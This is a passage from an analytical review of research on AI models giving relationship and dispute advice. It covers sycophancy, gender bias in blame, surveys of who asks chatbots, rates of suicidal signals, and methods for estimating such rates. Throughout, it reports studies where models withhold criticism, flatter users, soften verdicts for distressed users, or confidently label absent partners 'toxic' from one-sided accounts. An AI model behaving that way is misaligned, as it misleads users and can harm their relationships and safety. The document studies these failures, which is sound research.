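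Besides a good prior, a model needs to update correctly on evidence. Samanta and colleagues showed the same models 100 flips of a biased coin, a task for which Bayes' rule gives an exact answer. Smaller models updated too little, while larger models often updated too much and became nearly certain when the evidence was far too weak to justify it. So a developer who gave a model the correct rate of fault couldn't assume that it would combine that rate properly with the user's account.

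The closest they came to testing danger was a set of 100 cases of medical symptoms, divided evenly among four levels of urgency. Models recognised emergencies almost every time, but they also labelled between 54 and 95 percent of the urgent, non-emergency cases as emergencies. That may be tolerable when a quarter of cases are emergencies, as here, but much less so where emergencies are rare. Illness is also a different kind of danger from a violent partner or suicidal intent, so these error rates can't be applied to those cases.

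### A sad user gets a softer verdict

Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, found that a user's mood can change a model's verdict even when the story stays the same. They gave seven models 200 r/AmItheAsshole posts, once with a prompt to evaluate "the narrator" and once as a user's message. Among the posts where a model criticised the narrator, its reply to the user left out the criticism in 27.7 percent of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 46.3 percent for Llama 3.3. The other five models fell in between.

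These gaps look much larger than the near-zero lean that Isley and colleagues found. The models are older, but the prompts also differ. Only the prompt about a narrator explicitly asked for an evaluation, which would bring out more criticism than a bare post no matter who was speaking. So some of the missing criticism may be due to the model not being explicitly asked to judge.

The results on mood don't have this problem, because the researchers compared replies to the same user message with and without a note about how the user had been feeling. A note that the user was lonely raised the share of withheld criticism by 12.9 percentage points on average, and a note about distress raised it by 10.3. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest increases, at 17 to 25 points. A background note barely changed Claude's rate, but the rate rose by 16 points when the user had mentioned distress earlier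 in the conversation.

Good reasoning about who asks is unlikely to explain this effect, because joy raised the rate too, by 7.8 points. Fear and fault can be linked among askers, so a mention of fear could in principle be relevant evidence. But if misery and happiness both count in the user's favour, most of the effect must come from the mention of a feeling rather than from what the feeling suggests about the dispute.

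A user's distress may be a reason to ask about their safety, but a model can still say that the user was wrong to read a partner's messages.

### Gender and blame

Two studies from 2026 find that models blame men more than women for the same conduct. The studies report effects of different sizes, and much of that difference comes from whose gender each study changed.

In *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) took real forum posts about two people and rewrote each in all four gender combinations. In *Harsher on Male?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2026) used invented scenarios in which the asker had clearly behaved badly.

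| | Sharma and colleagues | Si and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts | 11,270 forum posts | 1,298 invented scenarios |
| Models | 4 | 10 |
| Was the asker at fault? | Sometimes, by the crowd's verdict | Always, by design |
| Whose gender changed | Each party's, separately | The asker's alone in public conflicts, both partners' together in intimate ones |
| What they measured | Whether the model blamed the asker | Whether the answer put all the blame on the asker |

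Sharma and colleagues found that making the poster a woman cut the poster's odds of blame by 9 to 52 percent, depending on the model. The gender of the other party, whom the model was not judging, had a much larger effect. Making that person a woman multiplied the poster's odds of blame by 2.7 to 9.2.

Those multiples make the change in verdicts sound larger than it was. They compare versions of the same post, and most posts got the same verdict in every version. Changing one person's gender altered between 5 and 19 percent of verdicts. Some of those changes favoured men but more favoured women, giving women a net advantage of 1.7 to 5.2 percentage points.

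In the intimate conflicts that Si and colleagues tested, answers put all the blame on men 23 percentage points more often than on women. In the public conflicts, the gap was 6 points. The intimate scenarios compared a man who had wronged his girlfriend with a woman who had wronged her boyfriend, so they combined the effects of the asker's gender and the other person's gender, which Sharma and colleagues had separated. The public scenarios left the other person's gender unstated, which isolates the effect of the asker's gender.

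Together, the studies suggest that models are slightly easier on women who ask and much harder on anyone who has wronged a woman. That would explain why the gap is small in public conflicts and large between partners, but intimate and public conflicts differ in many other ways, so this isn't proof. Sharma and colleagues also found stronger effects in conflicts about relationships. But even when they removed romantic and unclear relationships, making the other party a woman multiplied the odds of blame by about 2 to 4, so romance can't be the whole explanation.

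Si and colleagues' results give mixed support to one possible defense of the models, that men's misconduct tends to put women in more physical danger. Among the five kinds of intimate conflict, minor violence had the largest gap in how serious the answers made the conduct sound, as this defense predicts. But it also had the smallest gap in full blame, at 19 points. The gap for invading a partner's privacy, for example by reading their email, was 26 points, which physical danger can hardly explain.

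Differences in who asks don't offer much of a defence either. Men who post on the forum get blamed more than women who do, perhaps because they describe worse behaviour. But in Si and colleagues' scenarios the asker has admitted the misconduct, so a prior about fault should make little difference. The forum posts leave more room for doubt, and a developer would have to decide whether the rate at which men are blamed should ever count against a particular man.

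### What agreement does to the person who asked

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic answers made people less willing to repair a conflict and more dependent on the AI. They also found that people rated answers more favourably when the answers put less blame on the user, which gives companies a commercial reason not to reduce sycophancy.

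People also respond well to tactful disagreement. In Isley and colleagues' experiment, participants compared replies that told the asker they were wrong with rewrites that still said so but acknowledged the asker's perspective and looked for common ground. On a seven-point quality scale, rewrites of human comments scored 1.5 points higher than the originals, and participants thought the asker would be more likely to listen to them. Rewriting model-written replies raised their score by only 0.13 points, probably because they were already fairly gentle.

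The study suggests that a developer can make a model kinder without making it agree more, provided judgment and tone are handled separately. When the researchers only told Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive, its score for siding with the user rose from 0.47 to 0.56. When they had it reach a judgment first and soften the wording afterwards, the score was 0.48. The study measured opinions about replies and did not test whether anyone apologised. The researchers left out posts about abuse, so the finding doesn't cover people in danger.

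Many tests of sycophancy don't separate empathy from unwarranted agreement. When the researchers rewrote human comments to be more receptive, 98 percent of the comments still gave the same verdict, but their sycophancy scores rose sharply. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *FIGS* by scoring the two separately over ten-turn conversations. The eight models they tested tended to give in to the user or, when told to put accuracy first, to become cold and dismissive.

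It is also hard to estimate from these experiments how much harm assistants do, because researchers who want to catch sycophancy choose cases where it is likely to show. In all the posts that Isley and colleagues took from ELEPHANT, the crowd had blamed the poster. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote two versions of each scenario and, when a trial model failed only one, kept the one it failed. This is a sensible way to build a hard test, but the resulting failure rates don't describe ordinary use.

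Suppose a model tells half of the askers who were at fault that they did nothing wrong, roughly as the frontier models did on the condemned posts. In a test where every asker was at fault, it gives false reassurance in 50 of every 100 conversations. If 20 percent of real askers are at fault, it does so in 10 of every 100 conversations, and if 70 percent are, it does so in 35.

The objection doesn't challenge the finding that unwarranted agreement makes people less willing to repair a conflict, but it does affect how often that matters, since someone who did nothing wrong may lose little by feeling less inclined to apologise. If 20 percent of askers were at fault, about 12 percent of the people this model reassures would have been in the wrong. If 70 percent were at fault, that share would rise to about 55 percent, with no change in how the model answers.

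## Surveys and usage records: who asks AI for advice and how often danger appears

Experiments can't show who asks an AI about disputes in everyday life, because experimenters choose which disputes the model sees. Surveys are more informative here because they include people who never ask an AI for advice, but they depend on what people are willing to say about themselves. Usage records contain real conversations but leave out people who don't talk to an AI.

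### How many people ask, and which people

Roughly a tenth to a sixth of American adults take personal troubles to AI, depending on how pollsters word the question. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February and found that one in ten used chatbots for emotional support. At almost the same time, the health research organisation KFF (2026) found that 16 percent said they had got mental health information or advice from AI in the past year.

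Neither question is about disputes. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026), which gives the full results of Elon University's May 2026 poll, has a closer measure. About 27 percent of adults used AI for emotional or social purposes, and 53 percent of that group, or about 14 percent of all adults, said they turn to it for advice on difficult situations with other people. Wording matters even within this poll, since only 38 percent of the same group ticked "personal advice" in a list of things they had used AI for in the past six months. Someone who asks how to answer a rude text may not think of that as personal advice.

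If 14 percent of people ask an AI for advice, those who ask could still differ greatly from those who don't. In disputes where one of the two parties is at fault, the askers could be 28 percent of one side and nobody from the other. Survey data on which people ask are needed to narrow this down.

Adults under 30 are ten times as likely as those 65 and over to use chatbots for emotional support or advice. According to Pew Research Center, 20 percent of adults under 30 do so, compared with 13 percent of those aged 30 to 49, 4 percent of those aged 50 to 64, and 2 percent of those 65 and over. For American teenagers, Hopelab's *Lessons From the Field* (2026) cites one survey that puts the share at 12 percent and another at 18 percent.

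In a quarrel between a 25-year-old and a 55-year-old parent, then, the child is about five times as likely to be someone who asks a chatbot. A developer who studies family quarrels in chat logs will therefore mostly read the child's version, but the difference in chatbot use doesn't make either person more likely to be at fault.

Loneliness has a smaller effect. Among the emotional and social users in the Elon poll, 61 percent of the least sociable asked AI about difficult situations with other people, compared with 47 percent of the most sociable. The ratio is only 1.3, but the least sociable users are also the least likely to have a friend who would question a one-sided story.

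Frequency of use matters more. The figure was 71 percent among people who used AI daily and 28 percent among those who used it a few times a year. Daily users also send far more messages, so they must account for most of the questions about other people on any given day. Men and women ask these questions at about the same rate, which works out at about 15 percent of all men and 13 percent of all women. More men than women were in the emotional and social group, but a smaller share of the men in it asked about other people.

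People with poor access to care turn to AI more often. In KFF's poll, 30 percent of uninsured adults had used it for mental health advice, compared with 14 percent of insured adults, although part of that gap must be due to young adults being more likely to be uninsured. This pattern seems to conflict with a RAND survey of 1,009 young people, in which those who had recently spoken to a physician about their mental health were more likely than others to ask chatbots for advice, according to The Washington Times (2026).

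Both can be true, because having a problem is a reason to see a doctor and to ask a chatbot. But the two groups need different answers, because "talk to a professional" is easy to follow for someone who already has one and nearly useless to someone who asked a chatbot because they couldn't afford one. KFF found that 42 percent of people who had used AI for mental health followed up with a mental health professional.

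The most common reason people gave for asking AI about health was speed, which 65 percent called a major reason. Privacy was a major reason for 36 percent. The privacy of a chatbot could plausibly attract people with something to hide. The Elon poll weakens that argument, because only 31 percent of its emotional and social users trusted "completely" or "quite a lot" that their conversations were private, and 22 percent didn't trust this at all. It doesn't refute the argument, since a man who has read his wife's email may want to hide that from her without caring whether the chatbot's maker knows.

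### Teenagers involved in violence

None of these surveys asked people whether they had been in the wrong. The closest is a survey of nearly 11,000 teenagers in England and Wales by the Youth Endowment Fund, a charity concerned with youth violence. A quarter of the teenagers had used AI chatbots for mental health support in the past year. The Independent's *One in four teens turning to AI chatbots for mental health support* gives the share as 38 percent among victims of serious violence and 44 percent among perpetrators.

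The selection ratio for danger compares victims with everyone else, so it depends slightly on how many of the teenagers were victims. If a tenth were, about 23.6 percent of the others used chatbots this way, and the ratio is 1.6. If a fifth were, it is 1.7. So violence made these teenagers more likely to ask, but the effect was much smaller than the one controlling violence seems to have on whether women go to shelters, where Johnson's data suggested a ratio of about 35. A chatbot's users should therefore resemble the general population much more than a shelter's clients do.

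For fault, the relevant ratio is 44 to 38, which makes perpetrators about 1.16 times as likely to ask as the other side. With the illustrative mix of disputes from the theory section, this would put 57 percent of askers at fault, compared with 55 percent if both sides were equally likely to ask. Taken at face value, the forum labels pointed strongly the other way.

The survey and the forum measure different things, though, because the teenagers were seeking mental health support, while the forum's users wanted a ruling on a fight. Some of the teenagers were presumably both victims and perpetrators, and some perpetrators will not have admitted it. Still, unlike the forum's records, the survey includes people who didn't ask, and its results don't support the idea that wrongdoers stay away from chatbots.

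The child-safety organisation Thorn found that 15 percent of children turned to AI after an online sexual interaction, compared with 7 percent after being bullied or made uncomfortable online. Shame could explain the difference, since a child may find it harder to tell a parent about a sexual experience than about an insult.

People in trouble may also ask more often once they start. MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health* describes a survey of 1,340 people aged 13 to 24 by the research company Surgo Health, which classed 9 percent of young AI users as "emotionally entangled superusers". Those who reported being bullied were 3.6 times as likely to be in this group, and young people who had experienced violence at home were among the heaviest users. A selection ratio that counts people will therefore understate how much of the emotional use comes from people in difficulty.

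### People who let researchers read their chats

Surveys measure how many people ask an AI for advice but don't show what those people typed. Researchers can ask people to share their conversations, but those who agree are again a self-selected group.

In *Chat, Should I Leave Him?*, Tseng and Liang (2026) recruited 25 people who use AI for advice on sex, dating and relationships. They collected 90 prompts from these participants and interviewed 17 of them. The participants imagined the AI in several roles, including Interpreter, Therapist and Executive, according to *Tailored to you* (2026). They knew about sycophancy and overreliance, and had their own theories about how the AI works and prompting tactics for getting around its weaknesses.

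A sample of twenty-five people is too small to establish how common any of this is, and people who volunteer to discuss their prompts are probably more reflective than most. The roles are still useful because they show that most relationship questions could be requests for something other than a verdict. Someone who wants help interpreting a partner's text, for example, hasn't asked who was wrong. If people who ask for that kind of help are at fault more or less often than people who type "Was I wrong?", a single prior for "relationship advice" would be wrong for both groups.

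The supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* compares people who donated their chats with those who didn't. The researchers surveyed users of Character.AI, a service for talking with invented characters, and asked them to upload their chat histories, which 237 did. Single people had about 1.5 times the odds of donating that others had, holding the other measured traits constant. Donors also disclosed more about themselves to chatbots and had lower well-being than non-donors.

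This pattern is a problem for a study of disputes. Single people have no current partner to quarrel with, so donated chats would underrepresent the conflicts a developer wants to know about, while overrepresenting unhappy users. Participants could also remove sensitive passages before uploading, and an admission of hitting a partner is an obvious thing to remove.

The researchers used Heckman's selection model to correct for who chose to donate, but their equation for donation included only length of use, gender, age and relationship status, not well-being or self-disclosure. It is also unclear whether donors were more or less intensive users than non-donors. The supplement's text describes donors as more intensive users, but its table shows that more intensive users were less likely to donate.

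### What Anthropic's guidance study measured

A company can study its own logs without asking users to donate conversations. Anthropic did this in its study of guidance, using a privacy-preserving tool to identify 37,657 requests from March and April 2026. Health and wellness made up 27 percent of them, careers 26 percent, relationships 12 percent and personal finance 11 percent. The relationship requests alone come to about 4,500 conversations, far more than a donation study is likely to collect.

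These are still only Claude's users. Of the emotional and social users in the Elon poll, 13 percent had used Claude in the past six months and 83 percent had used ChatGPT. Twenty percent of people with incomes of $100,000 or more had used Claude, compared with 6 percent of those with incomes below $50,000. A rate calculated from Claude's logs would describe people who are richer and better educated than most who ask an AI about their lives.

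The researchers used a model to judge whether each of Claude's replies was sycophantic, based on whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly. The model detected sycophancy in 9 percent of all guidance conversations, 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12 percent of guidance conversations, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones.

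Anthropic suggests that pushback from users is part of the reason, but it can explain only a little of the gap. Users pushed back in 21 percent of relationship conversations, against an average of 15 percent in other domains, and Claude was sycophantic in 18 percent of conversations with pushback and 9 percent of those without. If those two rates held for every topic, raising pushback from 15 to 21 percent would add only about half a percentage point of sycophancy. For pushback to account for the whole gap, Claude would have to be sycophantic in about 85 percent of the relationship conversations where users pushed back. Something else about relationship questions must matter more, and the obvious candidate is that Claude hears only the user's side.

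The 25 percent figure describes Claude's conduct and doesn't show how many of these users were in the wrong. Anthropic's example of a sycophantic reply is agreeing, based on a one-sided account, that a partner is "definitely gaslighting" the user. That reply is overconfident even if the partner is gaslighting them. The same 25 percent could therefore occur whether one in ten users was at fault or seven in ten were.

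The pushback figure is no better as a measure of fault. Users may push back because they behaved badly and don't like hearing it, or because they did nothing wrong and the AI suggested that both sides share the blame. To use pushback as evidence, a developer would need to know how often each kind of user pushes back.

Neither Anthropic's study nor OpenAI's estimates of mental health risk show how often users are at fault. A company could easily have a model read the transcripts and then publish the share of users the model judged to be at fault, but those judgments, like the forum's verdicts, would be based only on the users' side.

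About 22 percent of people mentioned also seeking support from family, friends, professionals or digital sources. The real share is probably higher, because people have no particular reason to tell Claude where else they sought support. These users may have had a second opinion, which is reassuring, but they may also have practiced telling a one-sided version of the story.

The harm a sycophantic answer does depends on whether people act on it. *Tailored to you* describes two studies of this. In one, people reported following an AI's advice about health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. In the other, few people adopted moral advice that the AI had justified badly. Neither result is reassuring about relationship questions, where a fluent model can usually produce a justification.

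Anthropic used these findings to train newer models. In a stress test on relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. The test started from conversations that users had shared through the feedback button and in which earlier models had been sycophantic. It therefore shows an improvement on hard cases, but not how often the new model is sycophantic in ordinary use.

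### How often signs of danger appear

Developers have published rates for some kinds of danger. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users show explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 percent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users belong to more than one group.

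These small percentages represent many people. Information for Practice's *Voice-first chatbots will exacerbate AI's mental health threat* (2026), which carries an April article from the health news site STAT, puts ChatGPT's weekly users at around 800 million. Of that total, 0.15 percent is about 1.2 million people a week and 0.07 percent is about 560,000. The article still relied on OpenAI's October figures, six months after their release.

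OpenAI warns that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers significantly. For example, if a detector wrongly flagged 1 in every 1,000 users who show no such signs, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.1 percent, two thirds of the 0.15 percent published for suicidal planning. The announcement doesn't give the error rates behind its estimates, so outsiders can't tell how much of the published figure comes from false flags or how many real cases the detector missed.

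The rate also depends on whether messages or users are counted. OpenAI estimates that 0.05 percent of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. This is a third of the rate for users, even though the user figure leaves out implicit signs. Most of what a suicidal person types in a week is presumably about other things. An assistant that sees only one message should therefore start from a probability nearer to the message rate, 1 in 2,000, than to the user rate, 1 in 667.

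The share of users who show signs at least once can rise over a longer period but can't fall. If the same people showed signs every week, the yearly figure would stay at 0.15 percent. If different people did so each week, it would approach 8 percent of those who use ChatGPT all year. The true figure must lie between these, but we can't tell where from the weekly figure alone. So 0.15 percent is a reasonable start for estimating how many users are in danger this week, but a poor estimate of how many are ever in danger.

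### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of people in danger and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the rest. As with the heart rhythm test, its predictive value, the share of its flags that are correct, depends on how common danger is among the people it examines.

If 0.15 percent of 100,000 users are in danger, the detector catches 135 of those 150 people and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 99,850, or about 999. Of the roughly 1,134 people flagged, 135 are in danger, so the predictive value is about 12 percent. In a group of 100,000 where 10 percent are in danger, the detector catches 9,000 of the 10,000 and wrongly flags 900 of the other 90,000, so the predictive value is about 91 percent.

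| Share in danger | Correct flags per 100,000 | False flags per 100,000 | Predictive value | Still in danger among those not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 45 | 1,000 | 4% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 0.15% | 135 | 999 | 12% | 1 in 6,600 |
| 1% | 900 | 990 | 48% | 1 in 980 |
| 10% | 9,000 | 900 | 91% | 1 in 90 |

Where danger is more common, a flag is more trustworthy, but the last column shows that the absence of a flag is less so. In the 10 percent group, an assistant that assumed everyone without a flag was safe would be wrong for 1 in 90 of them.

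The platform-wide rate is therefore the wrong prior for almost any particular message. It averages over all users, including those who want help with spreadsheets. A developer who applied it to messages about being afraid to go home would dismiss nearly nine out of ten flags as false alarms when most of them might be real. A message's topic and wording account for most of the shift from the second row of the table towards the fourth.

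The overall rate of danger limits how large a high-risk group can be. If 0.15 percent of all users are in danger, a group in which 10 percent are in danger can contain at most 1.5 percent of users, because a larger group would contain more people in danger than there are. People seeking relationship advice are unlikely to reach 10 percent as a whole, but a narrow group of them could, such as people who write about both a breakup and not wanting to wake up tomorrow.

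A developer also has to avoid counting the same words twice. If the phrase about not wanting to wake up puts a message into the high-risk group, the detector can't then treat that phrase as new evidence. Within such a group, people who are safe sound much more like people in danger, so the detector will make more mistakes. If its false alarm rate rose from 1 percent to 10 percent, the predictive value at a prevalence of 10 percent would fall from 91 percent to 50. That is still four times as high as 12 percent, but much lower than the table shows.

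The same arithmetic applies to clinicians who try to predict suicide, and their task is harder. If 1 in 1,000 patients at a clinic would die by suicide within a year, even the imaginary detector would be right about only 8 percent of the patients it flagged. Clinicians must also forecast an act that the patient may not have decided on, while a chatbot's detector only has to recognise something the user has already written. Recognising such messages is a different task from predicting suicide, because a user who writes about suicide may never attempt it, and one who does attempt it may have asked the chatbot only about something unrelated, such as a recipe.

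The clinician's large advantage is being able to ask and then see the patient again, but an assistant can at least ask. A flag with a predictive value of 12 percent is too weak to justify calling the police, but it is a good reason to ask whether the person is safe.

Even experts find it hard to decide what counts as a good answer. When OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists rate ChatGPT's replies in serious mental health situations, the raters agreed with each other 71 to 77 percent of the time.

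### Violence from a partner

OpenAI's categories leave out danger from another person, the kind most likely to come up in a question about a quarrel. *I'm Thinking of Ending Things* (Ungless and Sastry, 2026) examined English-language conversations about breakups in two existing data sets and concluded that the models' advice put people at risk of harm, particularly people trying to leave a violent partner. The analysis was exploratory and gives no rate of partner violence, so it shows that such conversations occur and that the advice can put people at risk, but not how often.

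Chatbots may hear from abuse victims who never go to a shelter. Ashley Rumschlag of DomesticShelters.org told Nonprofit Quarterly that many people never seek formal services because they don't want to talk to someone, and that many think they aren't being abused because their partner hasn't hit them yet. DomesticShelters.org built its own chatbot for the many website visitors who don't reach out for help.

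Those victims are hard to count in chat logs for the same reason that shelters miss them. OpenAI's estimate of how many users are suicidal relies on explicit signs. A similar detector for partner violence would find people who write "he hit me" but miss those who ask how to stop annoying a husband who checks their phone. The second group may be in greater danger, if Johnson is right that control matters more than any single blow. A low measured rate could therefore mean that few users live with violence, or that many who do don't describe it as violence.

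Until someone measures this, a developer has only rough guidance from other sources. The data on English and Welsh teenagers suggest that victims of violence are more likely than others to ask AI for support, but less than twice as likely. If that held for adults, the rate of partner violence would be somewhat higher among people who ask AI for support than in the general population, and higher still among those who ask about their partners. But violence among teenagers is weak evidence about violence in adult couples, and abusers who watch their victims' phones could make victims less likely than others to ask.

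### How often conversations could distort a user's judgment

An assistant can also do damage when nobody is in immediate danger, by leaving people with a false picture of a dispute. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on three scales: whether the conversation could distort the user's beliefs about reality, whether the user was handing moral judgments to the AI, and whether the user was handing it decisions or actions that depend on personal values.

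Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. But the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential on any scale varied widely by topic. It was about 8 percent for relationships and lifestyle, roughly 5 percent for healthcare and for society and culture, and below 1 percent for software development, which made up around 40 percent of all use. As with danger, the average across the platform is a poor guide to the rate in conversations about a marriage.

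The 8 percent is lower than the 25 percent of relationship conversations in which Anthropic later found sycophancy, at least partly because the definitions differ. The 8 percent excludes mild cases, and the scale for beliefs rates a merely sycophantic reply as mild. The later study also covered only people asking what to do, who give a model more opportunity to flatter them than someone asking for a date-night idea.

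Checks on the ratings give reasonable support for the broad pattern but less for the exact rates. More than 95 percent of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. If a person rated a conversation mild and the model rated it moderate, the ratings would meet that standard, but only the model's would count the conversation in the 8 percent. The initial screen also missed slightly more than a tenth of the moderate and severe cases, which would make the true rates a little higher.

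The results are called "potential" because the researchers usually couldn't see whether a user's beliefs or decisions had changed for the worse. They found signs of such a change in beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and in actions in 0.018 percent, where users said so or described acting on a false belief. Some users regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, and made remarks like "it wasn't me". Both percentages are probably too low, because someone whose relationship ends after such a message has little reason to come back and report it.

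The conversations about moral judgment come closest to the question "Was I wrong?". Users almost always asked for the verdict themselves, with questions such as "am I wrong" and "who is right", and rarely pushed back. In the severe cases, Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and sometimes divided the blame by percentage. Such a percentage, based on one person's story, depends heavily on a prior, even if the prior is never stated.

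Like the sycophancy figures, these ratings don't show who was at fault, since none of the scales measures whether the user had behaved badly. A person who relies on Claude for moral verdicts gets a high rating on the second scale even if every verdict is correct, because the researchers are concerned that the user has stopped judging for themselves.

Users seem to like these conversations. In feedback that people chose to submit, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. Their share of the feedback also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma, McCain and colleagues can't say why. The models may have changed, users may have come to trust them more, or different people may have started sending feedback. Lahav and Siegelman had the same difficulty explaining the falling win rate in American courts.

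By the study's rough measure, about 1 conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, which includes acute crises and imminent safety concerns. That is more than twice OpenAI's 0.15 percent, but it is a share of conversations instead of weekly users, comes from a different product, and includes crises such as bereavement that put nobody at risk of violence or suicide.

The more vulnerable the user appeared, the more often the conversation had the potential to distort their judgment. The same model rated both vulnerability and potential for distortion, so some of this link may come from how it rates emotional conversations. If the link is real, the errors about fault and the cases of danger disproportionately affect the same people. A frightened person who asks whether they provoked their partner would then be among the most likely to get a confident answer that one side of the story can't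 justify.

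## Estimating rates for a population without profiling its members

Counting a model's labels usually gives the wrong number, even when the model is fairly accurate. A company would have this problem if it measured how often people who ask its AI about a dispute were at fault by having a model label each conversation "at fault" or "not at fault."

Quantification means estimating how common a class is in a group without needing a reliable label for each member. Esuli, Moreo and Sebastiani (2021), in *LeQua@CLEF2022*, compare it to describing a haystack instead of looking for the needle. They argue that someone with limited data should estimate the total directly, because labelling every individual correctly is harder and may need information the data don't contain.

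### Correcting a count of flags

A classifier's false positives and false negatives seldom cancel out. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) point out in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* that this biases a simple count of the classifier's positive predictions, so a classifier that produces more false positives than false negatives makes the class look more common than it is.

To correct the count, a developer needs the true-positive rate (TPR), which here is the share of at-fault askers that the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR), the share of blameless askers that it flags. If p is the true share at fault, the flags come from two groups:

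flagged share = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

Solving for p gives:

p = (flagged share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose the classifier flags 25 percent of askers, with a TPR of 80 percent and an FPR of 15 percent. Then p = (0.25 − 0.15) / (0.80 − 0.15), or about 15 percent. The simple count was about ten points too high.

Out of 1,000 askers, 154 were at fault, and the classifier flagged 123 of them. It also flagged 127 of the 846 who were not at fault. More than half of its flags were wrong, but the rate corrected for these errors is right. A classifier can be accurate enough to estimate a rate but too inaccurate to judge any one person.

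With the same classifier, a simple count is too low when fault is common. If 70 percent of askers were at fault, the classifier would flag only about 60 percent of all askers. The errors cancel only when the true rate is about 43 percent.

The correction becomes unstable when the classifier barely separates the two groups, because it divides by the difference between their flag rates. If the classifier flags 45 percent of at-fault askers and 35 percent of blameless ones, an error of one point in the overall flagged share moves the estimate by ten points. This is a risk with disputes, since nearly everyone tells a story that favours them.

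### Why rare danger is harder

When a condition is rare, a tiny error in the estimated false-positive rate can badly distort the estimate of how common the condition is. The imaginary detector from the last section catches 90 percent of people in danger and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. If 0.15 percent of users are in danger, it flags 1.13 percent of all users. A developer who knows both error rates exactly can calculate the true 0.15 percent from that figure.

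If the developer believes the false-positive rate is 0.9 percent instead of 1 percent, the estimate rises to 0.26 percent, and if they believe it is 1.1 percent, the estimate falls to 0.04 percent. Each error of 0.1 percentage points shifts the estimate by about 0.11 points, which is most of the quantity they wanted to measure. The same error would hardly matter for fault, where the rate is probably tens of percent.

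Measuring the false-positive rate to within 0.1 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, would take about 38,000 conversations that the developer already knew to be safe. Even then, the estimate could be from 0.04 to 0.26 percent.

Reading the flagged conversations works better. Careful reviewers would find that about 135 of the 1,134 or so users flagged per 100,000 were real cases. Dividing 135 by the 90 percent of cases that the detector catches gives an estimate of 150 people, which doesn't depend on the false-positive rate. But reviewers would be reading some of the most sensitive conversations on the platform, and the developer would still have to know how many cases the detector misses. If it catches 45 percent rather than 90, the true number is 300.

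### When the mix of users changes

Developers usually measure a classifier's error rates on one group and then use the classifier on another. This works under label shift, where the classes become more or less common but each class still looks the same. If the share of askers who are at fault rises from 20 to 40 percent, but at-fault people still write the same kinds of message, the classifier will still flag 80 percent of them. The correction formula then works even if the new rate is unknown.

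*Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (Fabris, Esuli and colleagues, 2021) describes an iterative method that Saerens and colleagues published in 2002. The method uses a classifier that gives a probability for each case instead of a yes or no. The average of these probabilities is a first estimate of the rate in the new population. The method then recalculates every probability by Bayes' rule, with that estimate as the prior, takes a new average, and repeats until the average stops changing.

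For example, suppose the classifier above learned from data in which half the askers were at fault. It would give a flagged asker an 84 percent probability of fault and an unflagged one 19 percent. If it flags 25 percent of a new group, the average probability is 35 percent. Recomputing the probabilities with 35 percent as the prior lowers the average to 27 percent, and the next two rounds give 23 and 20. The average eventually settles at 15 percent, the same answer as the correction formula. With finer-grained probabilities, the method can do better than the formula because it uses the difference between a borderline message and a damning one.

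Lipton and colleagues proposed a "black-box" method in 2018 that needs only the classifier's final answers, so it works with a model whose probabilities are unreliable or hidden. The developer uses labelled cases to find how often each true class receives each answer, then solves for the mix of classes that would produce the answers seen in the new group. With two classes this is the correction formula again. With more classes it becomes a set of equations, which suits disputes because both people may be at fault. Suppose a classifier behaves like this on labelled cases:

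| Truth | Answers "asker alone" | Answers "both" | Answers "not the asker" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asker alone at fault | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Both at fault | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Asker not at fault | 10% | 20% | 70% |

If the classifier labels 25 percent of a new group as asker alone, 32 percent as both and 43 percent as not the asker, the only actual mix that fits is 20, 30 and 50 percent. The classifier can make many mistakes, as long as its pattern of labels differs enough from class to class for the equations to have a single solution.

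These estimates assume that messages from each class look the same in both populations, which may not hold when people choose whether to ask. Selection causes pure label shift only if the decision to ask depends on fault and on nothing else that shows in the message. For example, a developer might measure error rates on forum posts and apply them to a private chatbot. If the chatbot attracts more blameless people who doubt themselves, their self-critical messages will trigger more false flags. If the false-positive rate rose from 15 to 20 percent, the 25 percent flag rate would imply that 8 percent of users were at fault, not 15.

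González and colleagues simulated several kinds of change and found that many methods that handle label shift well can fail under other kinds. No existing method they tested was robust to all of them. A developer can at least check whether any mixture of the two classes reproduces the spread of scores in the new group. If none does, the classes have changed. A good fit is only mildly reassuring, because a different mixture of changed classes might fit just as well.

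### Good group rates from poor individual guesses

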